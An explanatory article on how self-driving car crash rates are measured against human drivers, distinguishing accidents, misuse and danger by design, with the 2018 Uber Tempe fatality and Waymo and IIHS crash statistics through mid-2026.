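# Acceptable accident risk for self-driving cars: the comparison with human drivers, misuse and design choices

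## What is measured when a self-driving car is compared with a human driver?

A self-driving car drives itself without human supervision, under conditions that its maker has set, such as certain streets or weather. The hardware and software that do this make up an automated driving system (ADS). The largest published record comes from Waymo, an American company whose driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles in and around five cities by the end of June 2026. These cars occasionally crash, and some of the crashes injure people. Human drivers also injure and kill people, in very large numbers, so a judgement about how much risk a society should accept from self-driving cars usually begins by comparing the two.

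Self-driving cars and human drivers are compared by their crash rates, such as crashes per mile. These rates depend on which crashes are counted and what they are divided by, and a careless choice can make a car look twice as dangerous as it is.

### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls its speed. At Level 2 it does both, but a human must watch the road and remains responsible. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is switched on. A person in a Level 3 car may look away but has to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo taxi, needs no such person within its set area and conditions. A Level 5 car would have no such limits.

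The crash record of a supervised self-driving car reflects both the machine's driving and the human's interventions. *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) reports how often trained safety drivers intervened when companies tested prototypes in California. Between September 2014 and November 2018, they made 159,840 unplanned takeovers in about 3.7 million miles, or one every 23 miles. The crash count does not show how many of those moments would have ended in a collision without the takeover. A fair test of the machine therefore uses only miles driven without a supervisor.

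### The human toll

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, estimates in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) that 36,640 people died in US traffic crashes that year. This is a fatality rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles travelled. The rate fell further, to 1.02, in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026).

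The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives 18,460 American deaths for the same six months, about 10 percent more than NHTSA's 16,750. The Council, a nonprofit, includes deaths up to 100 days after a crash and crashes on private ground such as driveways and parking lots, while NHTSA counts only deaths within 30 days of a crash on a road open to the public. For comparison, the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* gives 1,602 deaths for all of 2024.

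| Place and period | Source | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | NHTSA | 39,254 | 1.19 | 84 million |
| United States, 2025 (estimate) | NHTSA | 36,640 | 1.10 | 91 million |
| United States, January–June 2026 (estimate) | NHTSA | 16,750 | 1.02 | 98 million |
| United States, January–June 2026 (estimate) | National Safety Council | 18,460 | 1.12 | 89 million |
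| Great Britain, 2024 | Department for Transport | 1,602 | 0.47 | 212 million |

The last column is the inverse of the rate, so 1.10 per 100 million miles becomes one per 91 million miles, approximately. This form is easier to picture, but it is a poor way to compare two drivers. In an example Waymo quotes from a checklist of good practice for such studies, one system goes 1 million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both systems exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50 percent fewer.

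The human fatality rate also changes over time. NHTSA puts the American rate at 1.08 in 2014, 1.38 in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025, so a car 20 percent safer than the average driver of 2021 would only have matched the average driver of 2025. The rate varies even more between states. In the first quarter of 2026, it was an estimated 0.47 in Minnesota and 1.60 in Mississippi. The national rate also includes deaths involving vehicles that self-driving cars don't replace. Calculated from the counts in NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*, motorcyclists made up 16 percent of deaths that year, while motorcycles covered 0.7 percent of the miles. Careful studies therefore use a human benchmark instead of the national rate. This benchmark is the crash rate of human drivers, adjusted to match the places and conditions in which the ADS drives.

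### Per mile, per trip or per person

A rate per mile tells how dangerous the driving is. It does not tell how many people die, because that depends on how much driving goes on. The two are linked by a multiplication:

deaths per person = deaths per mile × miles per person

Americans drove about 3,324 billion miles in 2025, and 36,640 people died on the road, a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. With a population of some 340 million, that is nearly 9,800 miles per person and a chance of about 1 in 9,300 of dying on the road that year.

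International comparisons depend heavily on the unit. The American road death rate in 2024 was two and a half times the British rate per mile, but nearly five times the British rate per person (taking Great Britain's population as about 67 million), because the average American drives almost twice as far. European comparisons usually use per-person figures. The European Transport Safety Council's *20th Annual Road Safety Performance Index (PIN Report)* (2026) gives an EU average of 43 road deaths per million inhabitants and 19 for Norway and Sweden. The American figure for 2025 comes to about 108.

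Someone deciding whether to take a taxi would want to know the risk per trip. At the average American rate, a five-mile ride carries about a 1 in 18 million chance that someone dies, inside the car or outside it. A fifty-mile ride carries ten times that risk, although the rate per mile is the same.

The choice of unit matters if driverless rides turn out to be cheap. People would then travel more, including people who cannot drive at all, and the taxis would add empty miles between fares. Economists call this induced travel. If every car drove itself, the death rate per mile fell by half, and travel doubled, as many people would die as before. If the rate falls by a fraction r, deaths stay below their old level only as long as travel grows by less than r/(1−r). A 25 percent increase in travel would cancel the benefit of a 20 percent safer car, while for an 80 percent safer car, travel would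 have to grow to five times its old level. Induced travel is therefore a serious worry mainly for cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers.

That calculation does not account for the trips that the new rides replace. Replacing a motorcycle trip reduces the risk of death even if the self-driving car is only as safe as an ordinary car, since NHTSA reports 28 rider deaths per 100 million motorcycle miles in 2024, against 1.05 occupant deaths for passenger cars. Replacing a train journey probably increases the risk. Extra travel also benefits the traveller, but not the pedestrians who have to cross busier streets.

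### Which crashes to count

People care most about deaths, but deaths are so rare that a fleet must drive an enormous number of miles before its death rate is reliable. Analysts therefore also count less severe outcomes. In rough order of severity, the outcomes they count are property damage, any injury, airbag deployment, serious injury and death. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports that American police recorded 6.18 million crashes that year, of which 72 percent damaged only property, 27 percent injured someone without killing anyone, and 0.6 percent were fatal.

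The least severe crashes are the most common and the worst recorded. According to an NHTSA estimate that Waymo cites, about 32 percent of injury crashes and 60 to 70 percent of property-damage crashes are never reported to the police. But a company with driverless cars must report to the regulator any contact that leads to damage or a claim of damage. Goodall shows how much the human crash rate can depend on which crashes are counted. A large study that fitted recording equipment to the cars of more than 3,500 American drivers found about 20 crashes per million miles, including harmless bumps, while the rate in official statistics for 2018 was about 2. Comparing a company's full list of scrapes with police records therefore means comparing nearly all of the driverless cars' crashes with a small part of the human drivers' crashes.

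The definitions become more precise as severity increases. "Any injury" still depends on someone saying they are hurt, and on a correction for people who never told the police. Airbag deployment is a useful middle category because an airbag either fires or does not, although it can fire without hurting anyone. A serious-injury crash is one in which at least one person is seriously injured or killed, whoever was at fault. Waymo takes the severity from the police report and classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone, inside or outside its car, so a crash that kills four people counts the same as a crash that kills one.

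According to the human benchmarks for Waymo's cities, human-driven cars have 3.77 crashes with a reported injury per million miles (one per 265,000 miles), 1.61 with an airbag deployment (one per 620,000) and 0.21 with a serious injury (one per 4.8 million). Deaths are rarer still. Less severe crashes happen more often, so they allow a comparison after fewer miles. But a system that avoids many of them might still handle rare high-speed emergencies badly, so a good record on less severe crashes is only indirect evidence about deaths.

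### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Comparing crash rates can mislead when the human rate counts crashes and the self-driving rate counts crashed vehicles, as an example from Waymo shows. Two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, but two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, or 1 per 100 miles. If a self-driving car also covers 100 miles and collides with a car from outside its fleet, the company records one crash in 100 miles, because it knows only its own mileage. Compared with the human rate of 0.5, the self-driving car seems to crash twice as often, even though each of the three cars drove 100 miles and had one crash.

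For a self-driving fleet in mixed traffic, the right human figure is therefore crashed vehicles per mile. This rate is a little under twice the rate of crashes per mile, because some crashes involve only one car and the average is about 1.8 vehicles per crash. National figures for 2022 give 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. It is easy to use the crash rate by mistake because official summaries usually list crashes.

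Deaths have the same problem. In 2024, 39,254 people died in 36,297 fatal crashes on American roads, and NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) counts 55,620 drivers in those crashes. Per 100 million miles, that is 1.19 deaths, 1.10 fatal crashes and 1.69 drivers in a fatal crash. If a company reports how many of its cars have been in fatal crashes, the comparable human figure is about 1.69. If the familiar 1.19 were used instead, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look 42 percent worse.

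Counting injured people instead of vehicles does not solve this problem. Suppose one person is hurt in each two-car collision. While the fleet is small, the other car is nearly always from outside it, so the company divides one injury by one car's miles. Once the fleet is large, both cars may belong to it, and the same injury is divided by twice the miles. The injury rate then drops even though nobody drives any better.

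### Human error and the 94 percent

NHTSA reports that 30 percent of American road deaths in 2024 came in crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver, 29 percent in crashes that involved speeding and 8 percent in crashes with a distracted driver. These groups overlap. The figure for distraction is almost certainly too low, because police forms record it unevenly. NHTSA also cites an estimate, based on observing drivers on the road, that distraction was involved in 29 percent of all crashes in 2019, with 10,546 deaths. Since an ADS does not drink or look at a phone, numbers like these make a strong case for automation. However, the familiar claim that human error causes 94 percent of crashes is a misreading of a survey of 5,470 crashes from 2005 to 2007. Investigators gave each crash a "critical reason", often the last failure in the chain of events before it, and in 94 percent of crashes they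 assigned that reason to a driver. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015) warns that the critical reason is neither the cause of the crash nor a finding of fault. If a driver braked too late on a badly designed bend, the critical reason would be recorded as driver error even if the bend contributed to the crash. Goodall also points out that human drivers would keep hitting automated cars for as long as humans drive.

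A self-driving car could still make some of the mistakes that human drivers make. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, sorted the driver errors in the same survey's case files by type. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) reports that 23 percent of the crashes came purely from failing to see or notice something and another 10 percent from incapacity, such as drink or sleep. Better sensors and a machine that never tires might prevent that third, if they worked perfectly. The rest involved misjudging what others would do, choosing to drive too fast, or handling the car badly, and an ADS could do any of these. An industry-backed group, Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, objected that the share rises to 72 percent once speeding and other traffic violations count as avoidable, according to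 Fudzilla's *Self driving cars will only stop a third of US crashes*. The two sides disagree mainly about how makers will program the cars. The group's optimism has held up better so far. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, a much larger reduction than IIHS's analysis would predict from better sensing and alertness alone, even allowing for the difference between Waymo's city streets and a national sample.

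## How do accidents, misuse and danger by design differ?

A crash rate combines harms with different causes. An accident is harm that nobody intended and that the designers tried to prevent. Misuse is using a machine, or interfering with it, against its maker's intentions. Examples range from a supervisor who stops watching the road to an attacker who takes over the controls. Misuse is intentional when the person means to cause harm. Danger by design is harm from a machine that works as specified, either because harm is its purpose or because its makers accepted the risk to gain something else, such as a smoother ride.

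### Misuse, accident and structure

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that AI policy researchers usually divided the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Their typical example of an accident is a self-driving car that crashes because it misinterprets its surroundings. Their examples of misuse include faked videos made to disrupt politics and drones that carry bombs.

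Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that the accident and misuse categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, which leads to remedies such as making an engineer more careful or denying a malicious user access. They argue that in many situations, changing that one person's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They call the remaining causes structural. Their example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one reading of history, its interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

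Induced travel would be a structural harm of this kind, since it could increase road deaths even if every car worked properly and every passenger behaved.

Danger by design answers part of this objection, because it covers machines that work as intended and includes decisions made long before a crash. But it still traces the danger to a designer's choice, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe also ask why designers under pressure keep making the same one. If a company replaces its engineers, the new team faces the same deadline and competitors. It is therefore easier to treat structure as a possible cause of accidents, misuse and risky designs than as a fourth category.

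### How vehicle engineers divide the causes

Vehicle engineers sort the causes of harm by mechanism, with three international standards each covering different causes. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed chip or a software fault. It assumes that the car would be safe if everything worked as specified.

ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) covers cars for which that assumption is wrong. A working camera can fail to recognise what is in front of it, and a specification can leave out an unusual road sign. The standard's term for such weaknesses is "functional insufficiencies", which are a particular concern in systems that use machine learning. The third standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks that exploit a vehicle's security weaknesses.

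ISO 21448 defines misuse as using the car in a way the manufacturer did not intend, excluding any use meant to cause harm. It distinguishes direct misuse, which helps to cause the car's error, from indirect misuse, which leaves the error uncorrected. A driver who switches on a motorway system in a city, where it then misses a stop sign, commits direct misuse. Falling asleep while supervising is indirect misuse, because the car would have made its error anyway but the driver is not awake to correct it.

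Some intentional misuse seems to fall outside all three standards. ISO 21448 excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, and ISO/SAE 21434 is about security weaknesses. Someone who sends an unaltered driverless taxi across town with a bomb in the boot exploits no security weakness and causes no malfunction.

Danger by design has no standard of its own. If a maker programs a car to follow too closely because customers dislike large gaps, ISO 21448 would treat this as an insufficient specification, just as it would if the maker had forgotten to set a safe distance. Engineers can find and remove the hazard without considering the motive, but regulators and courts usually have to consider it.

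### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by an automated test car. The car was a Volvo fitted with an ADS that Uber was still developing, and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

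The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between unknown object and vehicle, and finally classified her as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. It assumed that unknown objects stood still and that a vehicle in the next lane would stay in that lane, so it kept missing that she was walking towards the car's path. The design also made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

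This part of the crash was an accident, since Uber wanted its cars to avoid pedestrians. The ADS reported no sensor or system failure, so the problem was a functional insufficiency rather than a malfunction of the kind that ISO 26262 covers. Uber had reason to expect it, because the company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely.

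The car's next actions were an example of danger by design. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for any emergency that required braking harder than 0.71 g (71 percent of the acceleration due to gravity) or applying the brakes very abruptly. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real, and the operator could take over, although no alarm sounded to prompt her. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber added the delay because false alarms would otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason, which can itself cause a crash.

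The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how this choice affected the impact speed. If the car had braked at 0.71 g from the moment the system recognised the emergency, and the brakes had reached full force at once, the impact speed would have been about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, and under that limit the car would still have been travelling at more than 30 mph on impact.

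Another design choice probably mattered more. Uber switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever its ADS was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result on a test track, where a standard Volvo either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a great deal before hitting it. Uber had started testing on public roads without solving the conflict between the two systems. After the crash, it changed its radar frequency, and the two systems then ran together.

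Vasquez was responsible for the misuse. Uber banned phones at the wheel, but hers was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

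In ISO's terms this was indirect misuse, and it was easy to foresee. People are poor at watching a machine that seldom fails, and they get worse at it as the machine improves, which is called automation complacency. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in the eleven months to February 2018, although it rarely checked the video from inside its cars. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road. By relying on one person's constant attention, Uber built a foreseeable kind of misuse into its design.

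### Who is responsible

Calling the Uber crash an accident draws attention to the software, calling it misuse draws attention to Vasquez, the car's operator, and calling it danger by design draws attention to Uber's managers. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's weak supervision of testing, and the fact that Herzberg, the pedestrian, crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

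Prosecutors treated the crash as misuse. In 2019 an Arizona county attorney's office found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, according to Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

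Vasquez's lawyers argued that she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If that were true, Uber's own tools would have been partly responsible for the distraction, and her glance would look less like misuse and more like a design problem. But soon after the crash, Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's built-in tablet, and the tablet's data was inconsistent with that.

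An Arizona State Law Journal article, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in the operator's position to respond instantly. Nobody could have reacted to an alert that came 0.2 seconds before the impact, but an attentive operator would not have needed it, because Herzberg was in plain view for several seconds. It is more doubtful whether a person working alone can be expected to stay attentive for a whole shift while the car almost always drives itself correctly.

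Bruce Landsberg, then vice chairman of the NTSB, wrote that the crash "was not an accident", because accidents are unforeseeable and this crash was predictable. His definition is too narrow for judging a whole fleet, because a company can be certain that its cars will sometimes crash and still do its best to prevent every crash. But his point does apply to hazards that a company knows about and leaves in place. If the company could remove such a hazard but declines to pay the cost, the hazard belongs under danger by design, even if nobody wanted the harm.

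Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the same crash to illustrate structural causes. They say engineers switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote nine months before the NTSB published its findings, which record Uber's technical reasons instead. Both accounts can be right, since radar interference explains why the two braking systems could not run together but not why Uber tested at up to 45 mph before it had fixed the problem. When testing resumed, Uber held its cars to 25 mph and removed the one-second delay, and it reported no increase in false alarms.

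Arizona's rules added to the problem because they required a written statement of compliance only from companies that tested cars with nobody inside. Uber's cars carried an operator, so the company did not have to submit one.

The labels therefore work better for individual causes than for whole crashes. A database that lists the Tempe crash under operator error is accurate, but a reader who counts its entries will conclude that the remedy is better operators and miss the disabled automatic braking.

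### Drones, robots and weapons

A machine's safety record can be compared with a human's only if people do the same job, the harm from both can be expressed as a rate in the same unit, and that harm is only a side effect of the job. Driving meets these conditions unusually well, but the human record includes misuse, such as drunk driving and speeding, as well as accidents.

Deaths per parcel would be a fairer way than deaths per mile to compare delivery drones with couriers in vans, because a drone flies straight with one parcel while a van makes a long round with many. The people at risk would still differ, since vans endanger road users and drones endanger people who live under the flight path. If a drone crashes because its software misjudged the wind, that is an accident. If its maker left out a parachute to save weight, part of the harm is danger by design. The misuse that worries people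 most is turning a drone into a guided bomb, and no number of uneventful deliveries would show how likely that is.

For an industrial robot, the human benchmark could be injuries per hour when people do the same work by hand. A factory might meet that benchmark and still be at fault if workers regularly reach past a guard to clear jams and a cheap switch would stop the arm whenever the guard opens. This misuse is foreseeable, so a low average injury rate does little to excuse leaving out the switch.

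Human carers sometimes drop patients while lifting them, so a care robot that lifts patients could be compared with them on falls per lift. But a robot could also keep the number of falls low by discouraging patients from getting up at all. Patients would then lose strength and freedom, yet the design would look successful if it were judged only by the number of injuries.

An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack, is the clearest case of danger by design, because it works as specified when it kills. It can also have accidents, for example if it wrongly identifies a bus as a military truck, and a government can misuse it by aiming it at civilians. Comparing the civilians it kills with those killed by soldiers in similar attacks would provide a human benchmark for the accidents. The comparison would not show whether the intended killings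 are justified, or whether an army that risks fewer of its own soldiers will attack more often. The total harm depends on the number of attacks as well as the harm in each, just as road deaths depend on miles driven as well as the death rate per mile.

Competition may also push armies to adopt such weapons whatever their accident rate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, who thought that the United States would do so only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

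### What each category means for measurement

Accidents recur at a measurable rate. As long as the software, the roads and the weather stay much the same, last year's rate is a reasonable guide to next year's. It is least reliable for rare events. For example, nothing in Uber's record before the Tempe crash pointed to the death of a pedestrian. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33, another vehicle ran into the test car. In two, the test car struck a bent bollard and a parked car, and in the other two, a passer-by vandalised it. The fleet had also driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

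Anyone with access to the specification could have seen that the car's software did not account for jaywalkers and that the car would not brake hard once a collision was unavoidable. Makers choose such risks in advance, so an outsider can examine them before the car is driven. The crash rate reflects these risks only later, and only if they cause crashes often enough. Even then, the rate does not show whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost.

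Misuse is harder than accidents to predict from past figures. The rate of inattention changes as the car improves, because the people supervising it relax. Attackers deliberately change their methods. One aim of ISO/SAE 21434 is to help engineers keep up with "evolving attack methods", according to the standard's British edition, BSI's *BS ISO/SAE 21434* (2021). A year without a successful attack may mean that the defences are good or that nobody has tried yet.

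| Category | How the risk behaves | What to measure | What a crash rate per mile shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Recurs at a countable rate while software and conditions stay similar | Crashes by severity, against a human benchmark | Most of the risk, once there are enough miles |
| Unintentional misuse | Recurs, but changes as people come to trust the machine | How often supervisors look away, and how the machine responds | The harm so far, at the present level of trust |
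| Intentional misuse | Adapts to defences and may strike many machines at once | Results of simulated attacks, time needed to detect and stop one | Very little, since a quiet past does not rule out an attack |
| Danger by design: accepted risk | Chosen in advance and present in every copy | Specifications, known hazards, cost of safer alternatives | The harm, if it is frequent enough, but not whether it was avoidable |
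| Danger by design: harm as purpose | Depends on who uses the machine, and how often | Who is harmed, under what rules, and how many uses | Nothing useful, since harm counts as success |

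## What does the crash record of driverless cars show?

A crash rate measures accidents better than it measures misuse or danger from design choices. So far, only Waymo has published enough driverless mileage to give a reliable crash rate. Recent estimates covering all its cities range from 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, for crashes of any severity that a person would normally report to the police, to 95 percent fewer for crashes with a serious injury.

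### Waymo's figures up to June 2026

Waymo counts only miles driven with no human driver in the car. By the end of June 2026 it had logged 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so more than a third of the miles were driven in the first half of 2026.

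| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The crash counts in the table are calculated from two numbers that Waymo publishes for each outcome. For serious injuries, it reports 55 fewer crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.82 percent. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 expected crashes, so 3 happened. The percentages for individual cities imply that two were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

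Luck could have kept the count as low as three. If Waymo's true average over this distance were 8.8 serious crashes, it would have had three or fewer about one time in 40. Statisticians usually take that as the limit of what chance can plausibly explain, so the true reduction is probably at least 85 percent. The count itself is also somewhat uncertain, because Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report before publication. Three more serious crashes among the unknown cases would double the count, but the reduction would still be 90 percent.

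Waymo's cars also seem to have improved. In their first 71.1 million miles, they were in 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed, or 0.48 per million miles. In the next 200 million miles, they were in about 46 more, or 0.23 per million. Moving into new cities does not explain the drop, because the rate in every city is now between 0.23 and 0.32.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its taxis run. It includes only passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways, and measures crashed vehicles per mile.

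Waymo then corrects the human injury-crash rate for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Because the records contain only 68 percent of these crashes, Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47 percent. The 32 percent is a national estimate, and drivers in Waymo's cities may report a different share. Waymo makes no correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, because nobody has a good estimate of how many go unreported. If some do, those two benchmarks are too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears.

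The last adjustment is for location. Taxi trips are concentrated in dense districts, where human drivers crash more often. Waymo divides each city into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the share of its own miles driven there:

benchmark = sum over all cells of (share of Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell)

Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown, and do three quarters of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 3. A taxi fleet that drives half its miles downtown should be compared with 4, the average for human drivers on the same mix of streets. Waymo introduced this adjustment in October 2024, raising the injury benchmark by 29 percent and the airbag benchmark by 18 percent.

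Both adjustments make Waymo look better. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the injury benchmark would be 2.56 crashes per million miles and Waymo's reduction 74 percent. Without the location adjustment as well, the benchmark would be about 2.0 and the reduction about 66 percent, assuming that adjustment has the same effect as in 2024. There are good reasons for both adjustments, but even without them, Waymo's cars would have about a third as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers.

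The benchmark may also be out of date. Waymo labelled its download files for data up to June 2025 as using a 2022 benchmark, and American roads have become safer since 2022. If the human rate of injury crashes had fallen by a fifth, Waymo's rate would be 78 percent lower than the human rate instead of 82 percent lower.

### Types of crash

The reduction is much larger for some types of crash than for others. These are Waymo's figures for crashes with an injury:

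| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles moving sideways, such as in a lane change | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
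| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected from human drivers, probably because Waymo's cars rarely run into the car ahead but still get hit from behind. In rear-end crashes between two cars, an average human driver hits the car ahead about as often as they are hit from behind. A car that never ran into anyone, but was hit from behind as often as human drivers are, would therefore have 50 percent fewer rear-end crashes, which is very close to Waymo's 48 percent reduction.

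An independent study by IIHS, which American car insurers fund, supports this explanation. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) looked at rear-end crashes between two vehicles and found two in which a driverless Waymo hit the car ahead and 13 in which another car hit the Waymo. Per mile, Waymos hit the car ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40 percent less often, although with so few crashes the true rate could be the same as for human drivers.

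The IIHS study found no sign that other drivers run into Waymo's cars more often than they run into human-driven cars. They would if Waymo's cars often braked unexpectedly and caused the driver behind to hit them, which is one worry about self-driving cars. Waymo's own count includes such crashes whoever was at fault, and also crashes in which someone hits a Waymo that has stopped in the road.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the mix of crash types across all American operators with that of human drivers, which is possible without knowing the operators' mileage. Jang used a large language model to sort the companies' written crash reports into the categories of a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted. For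 crashes in which one car turns across another's path, the range was 0.23 to 0.46, but this is less certain because it depends more on the language model's reading of the reports. This kind of study cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often, but the results fit Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes have fallen the most.

### The independent study by IIHS

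Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were duplicates, and removing them left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that happened off public roads or while a human was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Two more reports were too incomplete to use, which left 736 incidents.

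For each of these incidents, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, or 22 percent. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of those, including 64 without a human driver.

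Those 64 crashes happened in about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on roads other than freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

The weak point is the researchers' judgement about which incidents people would report. But they were cautious and counted every "maybe" as a crash. If they had counted only the 25 definite cases, the reduction would have been 88 percent. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if they had wrongly dismissed 139 (45 percent) of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents that they judged too minor to report. That many errors are unlikely, since the police were involved in only 16 percent of the incidents they dismissed across all companies.

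The results by city differ from Waymo's own:

| City | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | IIHS: injury crashes, 2021–2024 | IIHS: all police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 81% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 76% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 77% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | none recorded | 3% more |
| Atlanta | 87% fewer | not studied | not studied |

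The Austin result means very little. Waymo had two crashes there in about 560,000 miles, and the human rate would have produced 1.9. (IIHS's own summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), rounds the difference to 4 percent.)

The 35 percent reduction in San Francisco is far below Waymo's 90 percent, partly because the two figures count different crashes. The 35 percent covers every crash serious enough to report, including those that damaged only property. Waymo says that police records in California systematically miss property-damage crashes, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS reduction in San Francisco is 76 percent.

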